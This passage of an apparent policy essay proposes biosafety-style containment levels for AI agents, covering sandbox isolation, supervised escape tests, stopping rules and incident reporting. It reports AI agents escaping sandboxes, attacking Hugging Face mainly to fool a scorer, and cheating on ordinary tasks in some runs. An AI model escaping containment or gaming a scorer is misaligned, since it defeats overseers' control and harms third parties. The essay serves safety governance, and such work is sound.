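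| Required isolation | Normal account security | A sandbox with an allowlist and narrow permissions | A virtual machine with no way out except a monitored connection to the model, and no service shared with other agents |
| Test of the barrier | None | Try forbidden addresses before use and after every change | The same, plus a supervised escape attempt by the strongest model available |
| Stopping rule | None | Someone outside the sandbox can stop the agent at any time | All runs stop at the first sign of a crossing, and resume only after someone outside the team has checked the barrier |
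| Reporting duty | None | Keep a record of near-misses | Tell anyone affected at once, and an authority by a fixed deadline |

Suppose a developer wants to run a hacking test like ExploitGym with the model's safeguards off. The work is Sealed for two reasons: the agent's task is to attack, and its safeguards are reduced. So the developer must give each agent its own fixed collection of packages. Using a package service with an internet connection, like Artifactory, would break this rule even before the first run.

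Next, an engineer tries to reach a list of outside websites from inside the sandbox, and every attempt must fail. A capable model then tries to break out under close supervision, with a second sandbox around the first. If both barriers hold, the test can begin. If an agent later finds a way into another part of the company's network, all runs stop until someone from outside the team has attacked the repaired barrier.

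The reporting duty would have helped Hugging Face less, because OpenAI didn't know at first that its own agents were responsible. Duties also have to fall on the right organisation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosting companies, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. Under that proposal, Irregular would have had to check the connection in its tests, and Anthropic would have remained responsible for its own model.

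AISI's July test, which had internet access by design, would not have met the Sealed requirements. A real scheme would need a way to grant exceptions, and someone other than the tester should grant them.

Several entries in the scheme can't be filled in yet, because nobody has agreed on a value:

| Entry | Missing value | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | How little hacking ability a model must show to leave the Sealed level | Companies' own thresholds and a classified American one |
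| Test of the barrier | The attacking model, its computing budget and the acceptable failure rate | No common figure |
| Stopping rule | How quickly every agent must stop | OpenAI's 35 seconds for its own research models |
| Reporting duty | The deadline, and how serious an incident must be | 72 hours in New York, seven days in a bill before Congress |

The acceptable failure rate is the hardest requirement to set. To show with 95% confidence that a sandbox fails less than once in 100,000 runs, a tester would need about 300,000 independent runs without an escape. At $10 a run, that would cost $3 million, and the tester would have to repeat the runs after every significant change. A Sealed rating might instead require that a specified model with $50,000 of computing fail to escape. This would not show how often the sandbox fails, but people could compare sandboxes by their results.

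Incidents also need a scale of seriousness. *The FRONTIER Act* defined catastrophic risk as the risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. No known escape in 2026 came close to causing that much harm. Industry has started on a finer scale for jailbreaks, a related problem. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a Frontier Model Forum proposal to rate them by how much capability they unlock, how broadly they work and how easy they are to use. A similar scale for escapes could rate what the agent reached, how far it spread and how long it went unnoticed.

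### Where the comparison with biology breaks down

Unlike viruses, capable AI agents look for gaps in a barrier, so a sandbox's rating has to expire much sooner than a filter's. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want them to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

The hazard also changes with training. Viruses mutate, but a laboratory can usually identify the species and look up its level. A developer deliberately changes its models several times a year, and the change may be in a model's behaviour rather than its skill, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. Each version therefore needs its own assessment. Public measurements provide part of this. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 78 reports on individual models and includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated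 in 8% of runs. Cheating is a reasonable warning sign of escape, though not the same thing, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to fool a scorer.

Weights are also much easier to copy than plutonium or a virus. An inventory check can reveal that plutonium has been stolen, but copying weights leaves the originals in place. Growing a stolen virus safely takes a laboratory and some skill, while copying weights takes only computers. Biologists can move an organism to a higher level if it proves more dangerous than they thought, but a developer has to settle the grade of an open-weight model before release.

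Some risk would remain at any containment level. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI creates a danger to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove, and asks who should pay when it goes wrong. Under American law, people who carry out some very dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, must pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. Applying this rule to Sealed tests would give testers a reason to take more precautions than the scheme requires. It would help victims less if the tester were a small company that couldn't afford the damages.

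These differences make grading harder, but developers don't have to fully understand their models first. Biologists drew up their levels when most of the infections in Pike's collection could not be traced to a known accident. They needed to agree on which safeguards each kind of work required, and to check that the safeguards worked. The rule that keeps an unfamiliar virus at level 4 until there are more data was designed for cases where little is known, and AI developers could adopt it for new models now. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) makes a similar case about AI and biological threats. He calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis because he thinks voluntary safeguards are not enough.

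This reply works only if some barrier passes its test. Level 4 laboratories can handle Ebola because suits, filters and sealed cabinets stop it. If the strongest model escapes the best available sandbox during a supervised attempt, there is no higher level to move it to. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposed bill from December 2026, would require independent testing before a system is used and ban the most dangerous systems outright. A graded scheme could have a narrower rule that forbids running that test until a barrier has held against that model.
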